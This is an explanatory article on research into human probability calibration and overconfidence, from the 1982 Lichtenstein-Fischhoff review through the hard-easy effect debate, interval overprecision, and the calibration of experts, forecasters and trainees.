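# Probability Calibration and Overconfidence: Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and What Followed

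## What does it mean to be calibrated, and what did the 1982 review find?

Probability calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A person is well calibrated if 70% of the statements she gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and the same holds for every other probability she uses. In 1982 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips published a review of the experiments on calibration. They concluded that people are usually overconfident, which became a standard finding in psychology. Researchers now use the same measures to judge people who forecast elections, wars and the progress of artificial intelligence.

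Calibration is a property of a set of judgments, not of a single one. If someone gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and it proves false, she has made no mistake, because she allowed a 30% chance of that outcome. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) gives the example of a judge who assigns 70% to each of 10,000 independent statements, only 25 of which are true. Something is wrong with that judge's probabilities, even though no single result refutes any of them.

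The review began as defence research, at a time when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency was paying for methods to help officials make decisions. Such methods need probabilities, such as the chance that a foreign army is planning an attack or that a project will run over budget, and often an expert has to supply them. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) collected the evidence on how good these estimates are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were then at the Oregon Research Institute in Eugene, and Phillips was at Brunel University in England. A revised version followed in June 1981 for the Office of Naval Research, and the 1982 version was a chapter in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, edited by Daniel Kahneman, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. The tables changed between 1976 and 1982, so figures may differ between the two versions.

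Lichtenstein and colleagues conceded in 1976 that in most practical decisions, a fairly large error in a probability makes little difference to the result. Poor calibration matters when the probability is near the threshold between two choices. Suppose one treatment is better when a patient has at least a 40% chance of a certain disease, and another is better below that. A doctor who says 45% when 35% is right would choose the wrong treatment.

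### From answers to a curve

Most of the experiments used two-choice questions, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. The person picks an answer and then gives a probability from 50% to 100% that it is right. The scale starts at 50% because anyone who thought their answer less likely than that should have picked the other one. In a variant, the experimenter names one of the answers and the person gives a probability from 0% to 100% that it is correct.

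To draw a calibration curve, the experimenter collects many such answers to questions whose correct answers are known or soon will be, and sorts them by stated probability, often in bands such as 60% to 69%. The experimenter then plots the proportion correct in each band against the average stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. On a two-choice test, at least, points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence.

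Suppose a person answers 200 two-choice questions. She says she is 90% confident in her answers to 100 of them and gets 75 right. She says she is 60% confident on the other 100 and gets 60 right. On her calibration curve, the point at 60% lies on the diagonal, and the point at 90% lies 15 percentage points below it.

### The Brier score

Curves are hard to compare, so researchers also use a single number, usually the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. In the example, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81; at 60% the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The total over 200 answers is 45, so the score is 0.225.

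Under this rule, people get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 if she says 100%.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in the early 1970s how to split the score into three parts. For two-choice questions the split is:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + (1/N) Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)² − (1/N) Σ nₜ(cₜ − c)²

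Here N is the total number of answers and c is the proportion of them that are correct. The sums run over the probability levels the person used. At each level t, nₜ is the number of answers, rₜ is the stated probability, and cₜ is the proportion correct.

The first part is uncertainty. On a two-choice test it depends only on how many answers are right, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that one might as well call it knowledge. The person in the example got 135 of 200 right, or 67.5%, so it comes to 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.2194. The second part is calibration error, the average squared distance between the curve and the diagonal. Half her answers are off by 0.15 and half by nothing, which gives 0.0113. The third part is resolution, which measures how well her probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Her two groups were 75% and 60% correct, each 7.5 points from her overall rate,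 and this gives 0.0056. Resolution lowers the score, so it carries a minus sign:

0.2194 + 0.0113 − 0.0056 = 0.225

Suppose a second person picks the same answers but says 67.5% every time, which is the base rate, or overall proportion correct. Her calibration is perfect, because 67.5% of her answers are right. But her resolution is zero, because nobody could use her numbers to tell a well-founded answer from a guess. Her Brier score is still slightly better than the first person's, at 0.2194, because the first person lost more by saying 90% when she should have said 75% than she gained by telling the two groups of answers apart. If the first person had said 75%, her score would have been 0.2138, better than both. Good calibration alone is therefore only a weak reason to value someone's probabilities. Lichtenstein and colleagues advised trainers to show people the parts of their score separately,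 so that nobody would learn to improve their calibration by just giving the base rate.

Squaring the differences removes their sign, so calibration error cannot show whether a person was too sure or not sure enough. Subtracting the proportion correct from the average confidence does show this. The first person's average confidence was 75% and she got 67.5% of the answers right, so she was overconfident by 7.5 points.

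### Choice questions

*The Psychology of Confidence* (1983), Perceptronics' final report on the navy contract under which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff completed the later version of the review, gives a typical result from such tests, in which people's confidence averaged 80% but only 65% of their answers were right. The shape of the curve matters as much as that gap. People do know more when they feel surer, but as their stated confidence rises from 50% to 100%, the proportion correct might rise only from 50% to 80%.

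Quite different groups showed the same pattern. In one study in the 1976 report, Hazard and Peterson gave 50 two-choice questions to 40 members of the armed forces at the US Defense Intelligence School. One question was whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. Lichtenstein repeated the test with 19 employees of her own institute, and Phillips and a colleague gave other questions to British undergraduates. All three groups were grossly overconfident, and Lichtenstein and colleagues noted how similar their curves looked.

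Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tried tasks on which almost nobody could beat chance. They asked people whether a European or an Asian child had made a drawing, and whether a share price would be higher or lower three weeks after its chart ended. People got 53% of the drawings and 47% of the charts right, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. In a third task, people judged whether a European or an American had written a sample of handwriting. Those who first studied ten labelled samples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than those who studied ten unlabelled samples, who got 51% right.

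Overconfidence is most troubling at the top of the scale, because a person who says 100% leaves no room for error and gives others no reason to hedge. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), which came too late for the 1976 report, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein found that answers people had called certain were often wrong. According to Perceptronics, people who say they are 100% sure are typically right about 80% of the time.

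That figure varies with the task and how well people know the material, though. In one experiment from the 1976 report, students took a four-choice class examination and gave a probability to each answer. In 77% of the responses they gave one answer a probability of 100%, and they were right 98.7% of the time. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein asked people to spread their probabilities over five possible movements of a share price. Only 40 of their 7,896 forecasts gave one outcome a probability of 100%, and just 12 of those 40 were correct.

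At least one good result had no known explanation. Before President Nixon's visits to China and Russia, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked 150 Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. The students had no training in probabilities and no special knowledge of foreign affairs, yet their curve lay remarkably close to the diagonal, except at the two ends of the scale and in a dip at 70%. Lichtenstein and colleagues offered no explanation beyond jokingly asking whether Israelis had a special gift.

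In 1976 the authors were already limiting their general conclusion to most tasks. They wrote that people usually overestimate how much they know, but that weather forecasters were an exception. They also reported that the people who knew most were underconfident on the easiest questions, while those who knew least were badly overconfident on the hardest. The summary of the June 1981 version, reprinted in the Daily Speculations blog post *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), lists among its main findings that overconfidence increases with the difficulty of the task. This is the hard-easy effect, and critics later based much of their case on it.

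### Intervals and surprises

Many practical questions have numerical answers, such as how much a project will cost or how long a machine will run before it fails. For these questions, researchers usually ask for a subjective confidence interval, a range that the person believes contains the true value with a stated probability. To give a 98% interval, the person chooses a lower limit and an upper limit so that she sees a 1% chance that the true value is below the range and a 1% chance that it is above. If she is well calibrated, 2% of the true values will fall outside her intervals over many questions. The percentage that actually falls outside is called the surprise index.

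In 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard University drafted a report of the experiment that started this line of work. The draft circulated unpublished for years before appearing alongside the calibration review in the 1982 book, as *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982). They wanted to know how well untrained people can assign probabilities to unknown quantities, and whether training would make them better at it. Their subjects were Harvard Business School students who already knew the basics of decision analysis.

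Each student gave five values for each unknown quantity. One was a value that the student thought the truth was equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and two more enclosed the middle half of the probability. The other two were extreme limits, which Alpert and Raiffa described differently to different subgroups. The table shows the results of the first experiment, from the 1976 version of the review.

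| How the students were to set the two limits | Surprises expected | Surprises found |
|---|---|---|
| One chance in 100 beyond each limit | 2% | 46% |
| One chance in 1,000 beyond each limit | 0.2% | 40% |
| "Minimum possible" and "maximum possible" value | Practically none | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" value | Very few | 38% |

The wording made little difference. Students asked for the lowest and highest possible values were still wrong almost half the time. For some students, Alpert and Raiffa ignored the extreme limits, fitted a smooth curve to the three middle values and read new limits off it. No more of the true values fell within the new limits, which suggests that the middle of each range was already too narrow.

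Alpert and Raiffa then tested whether people could learn. Three new groups gave ranges for ten quantities, then received a long report on their results, with an explanation and an exhortation to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (A fractile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it; the extreme ones are the two limits.) They then gave ranges for ten new quantities. According to the 1976 table, surprises fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups combined, and from 21% to 9% in the third, which took a decision analysis course for students from other departments. Across all three groups, weighted by the number of answers, surprises fell from about 34% to 19%. The middle ranges, which should have contained half of the true values, contained about a third before feedback and a little under 45% afterwards.

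The students made a real gain from a single round of feedback. But after seeing their own results, hearing plainly that their limits were too close together, and moving them apart, they still met more than nine times as many surprises as they should have.

Other experimenters found much the same before any training. Lichtenstein and colleagues' 1976 summary of the results was that 20% to 50% of true values lie outside 98% intervals, where 2% should, and the 1981 summary repeats that range. Ignorance of the facts cannot fully explain this. In a 1973 study by Thomas Brown, each question came with historical data. People predicting the consumer price index for December 1970, for instance, saw its value for every quarter from 1962 to the middle of 1970. Even with such data, 42% of the true values fell outside participants' intervals. On 11 of the 14 questions, participants could have avoided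 every miss by using the lowest and highest values in the data as the ends of their intervals.

The range of 20% to 50% leaves out some better results in the review's table. Selvidge, who asked about the habits and tastes of fellow students, found 10% surprises in one group and 7% in another. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards reversed the task by naming a value and asking how likely the truth was to exceed it. Surprises dropped to 5%, compared with 34% when people had to produce the limits themselves. Each group had only seven to nine members, but the size of the drop suggests that the method of asking has a lot to do with why people's intervals are narrow.

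Errors in such intervals can grow when the intervals are used in a larger calculation. Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed to a government study of nuclear reactor safety, which gave upper and lower limits for the failure rates at each level of its analysis, with a 5% chance that the true rate was above the upper limit and a 5% chance that it was below the lower one. If experts set those limits too close together at several levels, the errors compound.

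### How many answers it takes

Calibration is fundamentally a property of one person, but all these results pool many people's answers because a single person seldom gives enough for a stable curve. Some questions mislead nearly everyone, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and a handful of them in a short test will make a whole group look overconfident. Using a large number of questions gives some protection against this.

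A single person's calibration is hard to measure because chance can distort the results. Suppose someone gives 20 answers with 80% confidence, but in the long run only 70% of such answers would be right. She still has about a one in four chance of getting 16 or more right, which would make her look perfectly calibrated or even underconfident at that level. Brown and Emir Shuford thought that 15 or 20 questions could give fairly stable results if one assumed that calibration curves are straight lines and that people used a reasonably wide range of probabilities.

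Lichtenstein and colleagues were less hopeful. In 1976 they reported early results from simulated data for a person who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. On a 100-item test, the probability that she would appear perfectly calibrated could be as high as 50%. A teacher who relied on such a test might tell an overconfident student that she was underconfident, and so make her calibration worse. To guard against this, they allowed for 100 to 200 questions in each session, or 800 to 1,600 over a course of eight sessions.

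## Is the overconfidence real, or a product of the questions asked?

The children's drawings and share charts were about as hard as two-choice questions can be. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also studied what happens as questions get easier. They published those experiments in 1977, though Lichtenstein and colleagues had already described them in 1976. The results gave later critics a reason to ask whether people are overconfident at all, or only seem so because of the questions psychologists give them.

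In one of these experiments, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 50 psychology graduate students a long two-choice test of general knowledge, then separated the best scorers from the worst and the easy questions from the hard ones. The students who knew most were underconfident, while those who knew least were overconfident. Undergraduates who answered different questions showed much the same pattern.

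The pattern might have come from dividing a single test into hard and easy parts, because people facing a mixture of questions may judge each one against the others. To check this, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff made two separate tests from 50 hard and 50 easy questions in an earlier test. They gave the hard test to 48 new people and the easy one to another 45. The calibration curves were almost the same as those for the hard and easy parts of the earlier test.

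People did adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. Across 16 experiments, average confidence and the proportion correct correlated at 0.91. But people adjusted too little. The proportion correct ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. To be well calibrated on a hard test, a person has to say 50% or 60% most of the time and hardly ever 90% or 100%, and few people did this.

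*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reports that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants were overconfident on tests where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on tests where they got more. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect. An experimenter could therefore make the same people look overconfident or underconfident by choosing harder or easier questions.

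### Questions that mislead

In 1991 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued that the usual tests contained too many trick questions. People seldom know the answer to a quiz question outright, so they rely on clues. Asked whether New York is farther north than Rome, someone might reason that New York has colder winters, and that colder places are usually farther north. The clue is generally reliable, but here it gives the wrong answer. If quiz writers favour surprising facts, such clues will fail more often in a quiz than in everyday life. People whose confidence matches how often the clues work in everyday life would then be overconfident on the quiz.

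To test this, researchers define a complete set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draw questions from it at random. In the 1991 study, people got 72% of the city questions right and showed almost no overconfidence, but on ordinary general knowledge questions they got 53% right and were overconfident.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that the questions about cities were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. When they asked people to compare American states, people got 68% right on population, 51% on voting rates and 49% on levels of education, and their confidence was higher than their accuracy. Griffin and Tversky proposed that people are overconfident because they attend to how strongly the evidence points one way and neglect how reliable it is, as when an employer is impressed by a glowing reference from someone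 who barely knows the applicant.

Juslin and colleagues tried to settle the matter by pooling the studies of two-choice general knowledge questions available to them in 1998. They had 35 sets of results from randomly drawn questions and 95 from other questions.

| | Questions drawn at random | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Proportion correct | 72% | 64% |
| Overconfidence | 1 point | 9 points |
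| Overconfidence on hard sets of equal difficulty (65% correct) | 5 points | 10 points |

People were equally confident on both kinds of questions but got fewer right when the questions were not randomly sampled, as Gigerenzer's argument predicts. The last row at least partly answers Griffin and Tversky, because random sampling still halved overconfidence when the two kinds of questions were equally hard. Some overconfidence remained, though, and the comparison includes only 12 randomly drawn sets.

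The same criticism applies to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's separate tests. The participants were new, but the hard questions came from an earlier test, where people had often got them wrong. A set of questions chosen this way is likely to include many that mislead people.

### Errors in reporting

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu raised a different problem in 1994. People do not turn a feeling of confidence into a number the same way each time, and this random error alone can make them look miscalibrated.

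Suppose a person gives 300 answers, each with a 70% chance of being right. Her stated confidence scatters evenly around 70%, so she says 50% for 100 answers, 70% for another 100 and 90% for the rest. About 70 answers in each group will be right. She will look 20 points overconfident when she says 90% and 20 points underconfident when she says 50%, yet her average confidence is 70%, which matches her expected accuracy.

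The errors cancel out in this example, so they cannot explain why a group's average confidence is higher than its accuracy, but they do not cancel near the ends of the scale. On a two-choice test, the right report for a pure guess is 50%, and nobody can report less. Someone who guesses every answer and whose reports scatter evenly over 50%, 60% and 70% will have an average confidence of 60% and look overconfident by 10 points. On very easy questions, the right report is close to 100%, and nobody can report more, so the same kind of error makes people look underconfident. Together these errors produce a hard-easy effect.

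Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of this error from almost 40,000 answers collected in their own laboratory. It would produce about 6 points of overconfidence on a test where people got 50% right. In the studies that had not drawn their questions at random, the trend implied about 20 points on such a test, so this error accounts for less than a third of that overconfidence.

Another part of the hard-easy effect comes from using the same score to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose a person's average confidence is 75% and in the long run she gets 75% right. If she is lucky and gets 80% on one test, the test looks easy and she looks underconfident by 5 points. If she is unlucky and gets 70%, the test looks hard and she looks overconfident by 5 points. In 1999, Joshua Klayman and colleagues avoided this by using some of the answers to measure difficulty and the rest to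 measure overconfidence, and they no longer found a significant hard-easy effect across eight topics.

Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own randomly drawn sets for both problems and found that little of the hard-easy effect remained. The remaining trend implied 3 points of overconfidence on a test where people got 50% of the answers right and 6 points of underconfidence on one where they got 100% right. It was not statistically significant. Juslin and colleagues warned that errors in the two corrections could add up.

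Juslin and colleagues concluded that two-choice questions provide little or no evidence of a bias in how people think. One popular explanation of overconfidence is that people search their memories for reasons why they are right and overlook reasons why they might be wrong. Juslin and colleagues questioned this explanation because people are underconfident on easy tests, where the search would have to favor reasons why they might be wrong. They could not find any study with randomly drawn questions in which people answered more than 75% correctly and were still significantly overconfident.

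Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), went further and argued that the hard-easy effect reveals nothing about how people form their confidence. Let d be the proportion correct on a test and f the average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Over a series of tests,

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

The hard-easy effect means that this covariance is negative, so overconfidence falls as scores rise. That must happen whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than scores do. Someone whose confidence has nothing to do with the questions will show the effect, because cov(d, f) is then zero. Someone who states the exact chance that each of her answers is right will also show it, because luck still changes her scores. Because both kinds of judge show the effect, finding it cannot support one theory of confidence over another.

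Merkle's proof, though, covers only whether the effect appears, not its size. Luck matters less as the number of answers grows. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's hard test, 48 people gave about 2,400 answers, so luck of this kind can explain very little of the result.

Several researchers still believed the bias was real. In 1996 Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell defended a model in which people use cut-off points to turn a feeling of certainty into a number. In this model, people do not move the cut-off points far enough when a test gets harder. Gideon Keren concluded in 1997 that enough studies had found overconfidence with carefully randomised questions, and that it was not just a statistical artefact. Juslin and colleagues objected that these studies relied on hard questions, where random error makes people look overconfident anyway.

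Their objection has merit, but requiring overconfidence at most levels of difficulty is a strict standard. A person who says 70% on every test, however hard, has a real fault but would not meet it. For two-choice questions, the fairest reading is that most of the average overconfidence came from the choice of questions and a smaller amount remains on hard ones.

### Ranges instead of choices

The case for a real bias is stronger when people give a range for an unknown number. Juslin and colleagues themselves accepted that people are much more overconfident here. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found large overconfidence in 2004 even when they sampled the questions fairly, so trick questions cannot be the main cause. Researchers now call being too sure that one knows the truth "overprecision". They often measure it by the hit rate, the share of a person's ranges that contain the true value.

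The difficulty of the questions also affects these results. In 1974 Gordon Pitz asked people to divide the possible values of each number into three parts they considered equally likely, so a third of the true values should have fallen in the middle part. The middle part contained 23% of the true values for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings, and 47% for the ages of famous people, which Pitz expected his participants to know most about.

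The way the experimenter asks can change the result even more. In a 1975 experiment, Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards cut surprises from 34% to 5% by naming values and asking people for probabilities. One possible reason is that the named values, such as 25 million for the population of Canada, gave people a hint about the answer. Surprises rose to 20% when people had to mark their odds on a logarithmic scale.

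Advice meant to help can make ranges worse. In 1974, Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to check that the middle range they gave for each quantity held half of the probability. Most students who changed their ranges after checking made them narrower. Only 25% of the true values fell in the final middle ranges, and 47% fell outside the extreme limits.

In some experiments people's ranges are too wide. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, showed 446 people photographs of strangers and asked them to guess each person's weight. On average, they gave themselves a 66% chance of being within ten pounds, but only 36% of their guesses were that close. In a second study, 115 people guessed weights from photographs and gave ranges meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true weight, but 69% of the ranges contained it. So people were overconfident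 about weights when they gave a probability and underconfident when they gave a range, the reverse of what Seaver and colleagues found. One difference is that Seaver and colleagues asked for 98% ranges, which require people to think about unlikely values.

In a newer method, people fill in a form by spreading their probability over a full set of possible outcomes. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge found in 2010 that this led to wider ranges and higher hit rates. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people were assigning some probability to outcomes they thought impossible, just because the form listed them. In ten preregistered studies, they had some participants fill in the form and then measured everyone's confidence the same way. Filling in the form usually made people more confident in their original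 guess.

One of these studies also suggests that the width of a range may be a poor measure of how sure people feel. Football fans predicted how many points a team would score, and could bet a 20-cent bonus on being within five points. Fans who rated their confidence higher were more willing to bet (a correlation of 0.28), but the width of the fans' 90% ranges was almost unrelated to betting (−0.05). The low hit rates still matter, because a planner who relies on a range that is too narrow will underestimate the uncertainty, however sure the person who gave it felt.

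### Why the ranges are too narrow

An early explanation for overly narrow ranges was anchoring: people start from their best guess and do not move far enough from it. If so, asking for the middle values first should make the extreme limits worse. In 1975 Judith Selvidge found the opposite, with 8% surprises when people gave the middle values first and 16% when they gave the extreme limits first. In 1999 Juslin and colleagues found some anchoring but attributed most of the difference in overconfidence between ranges and other formats to random error in the limits. Because most of the probability lies near the centre, a limit set too close to the best guess loses more true values than a limit set too far out by the same amount gains.

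Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster suggested in 1995 that people want their estimates to be useful as well as accurate. Someone who says a journey will take between three hours and five days will probably be right, but the range is too wide to help anyone plan.

Alpert and Raiffa had assumed that their students would not admit how little they knew. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, tested this by separating two sources of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster has to predict how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. Commuting times vary between workers, and the forecaster does not know exactly how. Her probabilities should allow for both sources of uncertainty, and so should be more spread out than the real commuting times.

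In the first of three experiments, 594 people spread their probabilities over bands of commuting times, incomes, house prices, education levels and temperatures in American cities that the researchers had drawn at random. On average, their probabilities were about as spread out as the real figures, or slightly less. They therefore judged roughly how much the figures vary, but did not widen the spread to allow for their own ignorance. Their confidence was about 10 points higher than their accuracy. Telling some of them the true median helped them place their estimates better but did not narrow the spread. In a second experiment, people did not spread their probabilities any further when the researchers stopped giving them helpful information halfway through.

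A third experiment, with 960 people, showed where the reasoning goes wrong. One group estimated what share of people or things fell in the most common band, whichever band that was. Their average answer was 42%, close to the true 41%. Another group chose the band they thought most common and estimated the chance that a random case would fall in it. Their estimate should have been lower than the first group's unless they were certain they had chosen the right band. It averaged 41%, but only 28% of cases fell in the bands they chose.

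Some of them did take their own ignorance into account, giving lower probabilities when they doubted that they had chosen the right band. But those who felt very sure gave higher probabilities than the first group's estimates for the most common band, which makes no sense because no band can hold more cases than the most common one. Soll and colleagues concluded that people average the two sources of uncertainty when they should add them.

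This also helps to explain a result in *Wide of the Mark* (2015) that seemed to contradict the rest. Don Moore, Ashli Carter and Heather Yang asked people about chance events with known probabilities, such as where a ball will land after bouncing down through rows of pegs. People spread their probabilities too widely, yet their ranges still contained the outcome too rarely. Soll and colleagues attribute this to people misjudging where the outcomes would centre and not widening their ranges enough to allow for that error. When Moore and Schatz used numbered bingo balls, which leave people much less to misjudge, 50% ranges contained the number drawn 66% of the time.

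Soll and colleagues tested members of the public, who earned bonuses of less than a dollar on average. They left open whether experts who regularly assess risks would make the same mistake.

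## Are experts better calibrated, and does training help?

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, answering questions that had little to do with their work. Experts might do better, depending on their kind of expertise. They may know the subject well, understand probability and the mistakes people usually make with it, or have years of practice giving probabilities and seeing the outcomes. Many experts have only one of these advantages, and each affects calibration differently.

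### Knowing the subject

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested psychology graduate students on psychology and general knowledge. On questions of equal difficulty, the students were no better calibrated in their own field than outside it. Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that political experts who made forecasts outside their speciality were as accurate as those who made them within it.

The clearest comparison of experts and novices comes from *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008). They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals to answer 40 questions with ranges they were 90% sure contained the true value. Half the questions were about the university and half were about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design keeps differences in age or education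 from being mistaken for an effect of expertise.

| | Questions about percentages | Questions about quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' hit rate | 44% | 43% |
| Novices' hit rate | 41% | 36% |
| Distance from the middle of the range to the true value | Smaller for experts | Smaller for experts |
| Width of the range | Narrower for experts | No reliable difference |

A well-calibrated group would have had a hit rate of 90%. On percentages, the small difference in hit rate between experts and novices was not statistically significant. The experts' guesses were closer to the truth, but their ranges were narrower, which cancelled most of the gain in hit rate. Someone who is typically 5 points off and allows 4 points either way will miss about as often as someone who is typically 10 points off and allows 8.

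Experts did have a higher hit rate on quantities, mainly because the students did so badly on the IT industry questions. The true values for those questions averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions. The students' guesses about the IT industry were further off than the professionals', yet the students gave narrower ranges.

McKenzie and colleagues also asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected hit rates of 75% for experts and 48% for novices. They were roughly right about the novices but far too optimistic about the experts. People who consult an expert can expect a better estimate and a more informative range, but the range is not necessarily more likely to contain the truth.

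McKenzie and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that had similar results. In 2003 Dilek Önkal and colleagues compared currency experts with well-informed novices. The experts predicted exchange rates better, but both groups' 90% ranges contained the true rate only 40% to 56% of the time. In a 1991 study of share prices, graduate students in finance were more overconfident than undergraduates.

### Knowing about probability

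Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, tested eight people who had spent years studying overconfidence: themselves, two of their research assistants and four other psychologists. They compared this group with 12 people who had no training and 15 who had taken part in their earlier training experiments.

Everyone answered 500 two-choice questions, such as which of two cities has more people or which of two events happened first. The authors defined difficulty in advance by comparing the two numbers behind each question. A question counted as easy if one city had ten times the population of the other, and as hard if the populations were almost equal. This avoided using the same answers to measure both difficulty and overconfidence.

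| | Untrained | Trained | Probability experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Overconfidence | 6 points | −3 points | −7 points |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given 100% | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Proportion of those that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |

All eight experts were underconfident, and their calibration error was about as large as that of people who had never heard of calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought the experts had been so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. They had no earlier scores for these experts, but otherwise similar employees of Lichtenstein's institute, who had known nothing about calibration, were overconfident.

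The experts did have one real advantage. Let r be average confidence and c the proportion correct, on the easy questions (e) and the hard ones (h). Sensitivity to difficulty is then

(rₑ − rₕ) / (cₑ − cₕ)

A person whose confidence adjusts fully to difficulty scores 1, and one who is equally confident on easy and hard questions scores 0. The experts averaged 0.60, the untrained group 0.37 and the trained group 0.30. So when accuracy rose by 10 points, the experts' confidence rose by about 6 points and the other groups' by 3 or 4. Even the experts showed a clear hard-easy effect.

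This also makes it hard to say which group was best calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the experts would have been neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got 58% right. The figure was 63% for the trained group and 78% for the untrained group. The trained group may have come out best because the difficulty of this test happened to match their usual level of confidence.

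The study had only eight experts, two of them its authors, so it cannot show how knowledge of the research affects people in general. It does show that knowing about a bias can lead people to make the opposite error. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff hoped that readers who knew about both errors would avoid them, and offered to score the first 40 who wrote in to try.

### Practice with feedback

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to overconfidence. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to each forecast to show how sure the forecaster was. US National Weather Service forecasters have given the public probabilities of rain since 1965. When Lichtenstein and colleagues noted this exception in 1976, forecasters typically had several years' experience estimating probabilities.

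Forecasters also did well with ranges. In 1974 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that forecasters' 50% ranges for temperatures contained the true value 45% of the time, and their 75% ranges 73% of the time. Before feedback, the 50% ranges given by Alpert and Raiffa's students had contained the true value only about a third of the time.

Gideon Keren found similarly good calibration among expert bridge players in 1987. In bridge, the side that wins the bidding commits to taking a certain number of tricks, and Keren asked players for the probability that it would succeed. The experts' probabilities matched the results closely, and better than the amateurs' did.

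Forecasters and bridge players repeatedly make the same kind of judgment and soon find out whether they were right. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days can count how many of them were wet. Practice may not fully explain good calibration, though. Lichtenstein and colleagues cautioned that forecasters' well-calibrated temperature ranges might reflect training, special instructions or something about temperature itself.

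In a 1982 study by Lawrence Tomassini and colleagues, which McKenzie and colleagues describe, auditors gave 98% ranges for the balances in financial accounts, and 93% of the true values fell inside. Most groups do far worse. But the researchers had trained the auditors in detail and let them revise their answers, so professional experience may not explain the result.

National security officials also judge uncertain events for a living. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, giving high probabilities to statements that turned out to be false.

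Some questions were about the present and others about the future, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a certain date. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), the overconfidence was consistent across civilians and military officers, men and women, and Americans and non-Americans. The general public is overconfident too. As in any such study, the choice of questions could account for part of the overconfidence. But officials also get little chance to learn from their estimates. Someone who estimates the probability of a ceasefire may wait months for the outcome, and her next question may be about a different country and a different kind of event.

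Professional economic forecasters get more regular feedback but may do little better. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economists that began in 1968. The forecasters' confidence averaged 53%, but they were right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

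The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, gives a more favourable account of the same survey. On average, the uncertainty that forecasters stated matched the size of their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer horizons. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, because a near miss is a complete failure in a count of correct forecasts but adds little to the average size of the errors.

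Even so, these results suggest that regular feedback alone is not enough. Quarterly surveys also give people far less practice than daily weather forecasting. A survey participant needs five years to complete 20 rounds, which a weather forecaster can do in three weeks.

### What training changes

If practice with feedback makes weather forecasters well calibrated, intensive practice should help other people too. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested this in two experiments with 24 people in all. In each of the first experiment's 11 sessions, people gave 200 probabilities and then received comprehensive feedback on their calibration. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The second experiment had only three training sessions and showed the same pattern.

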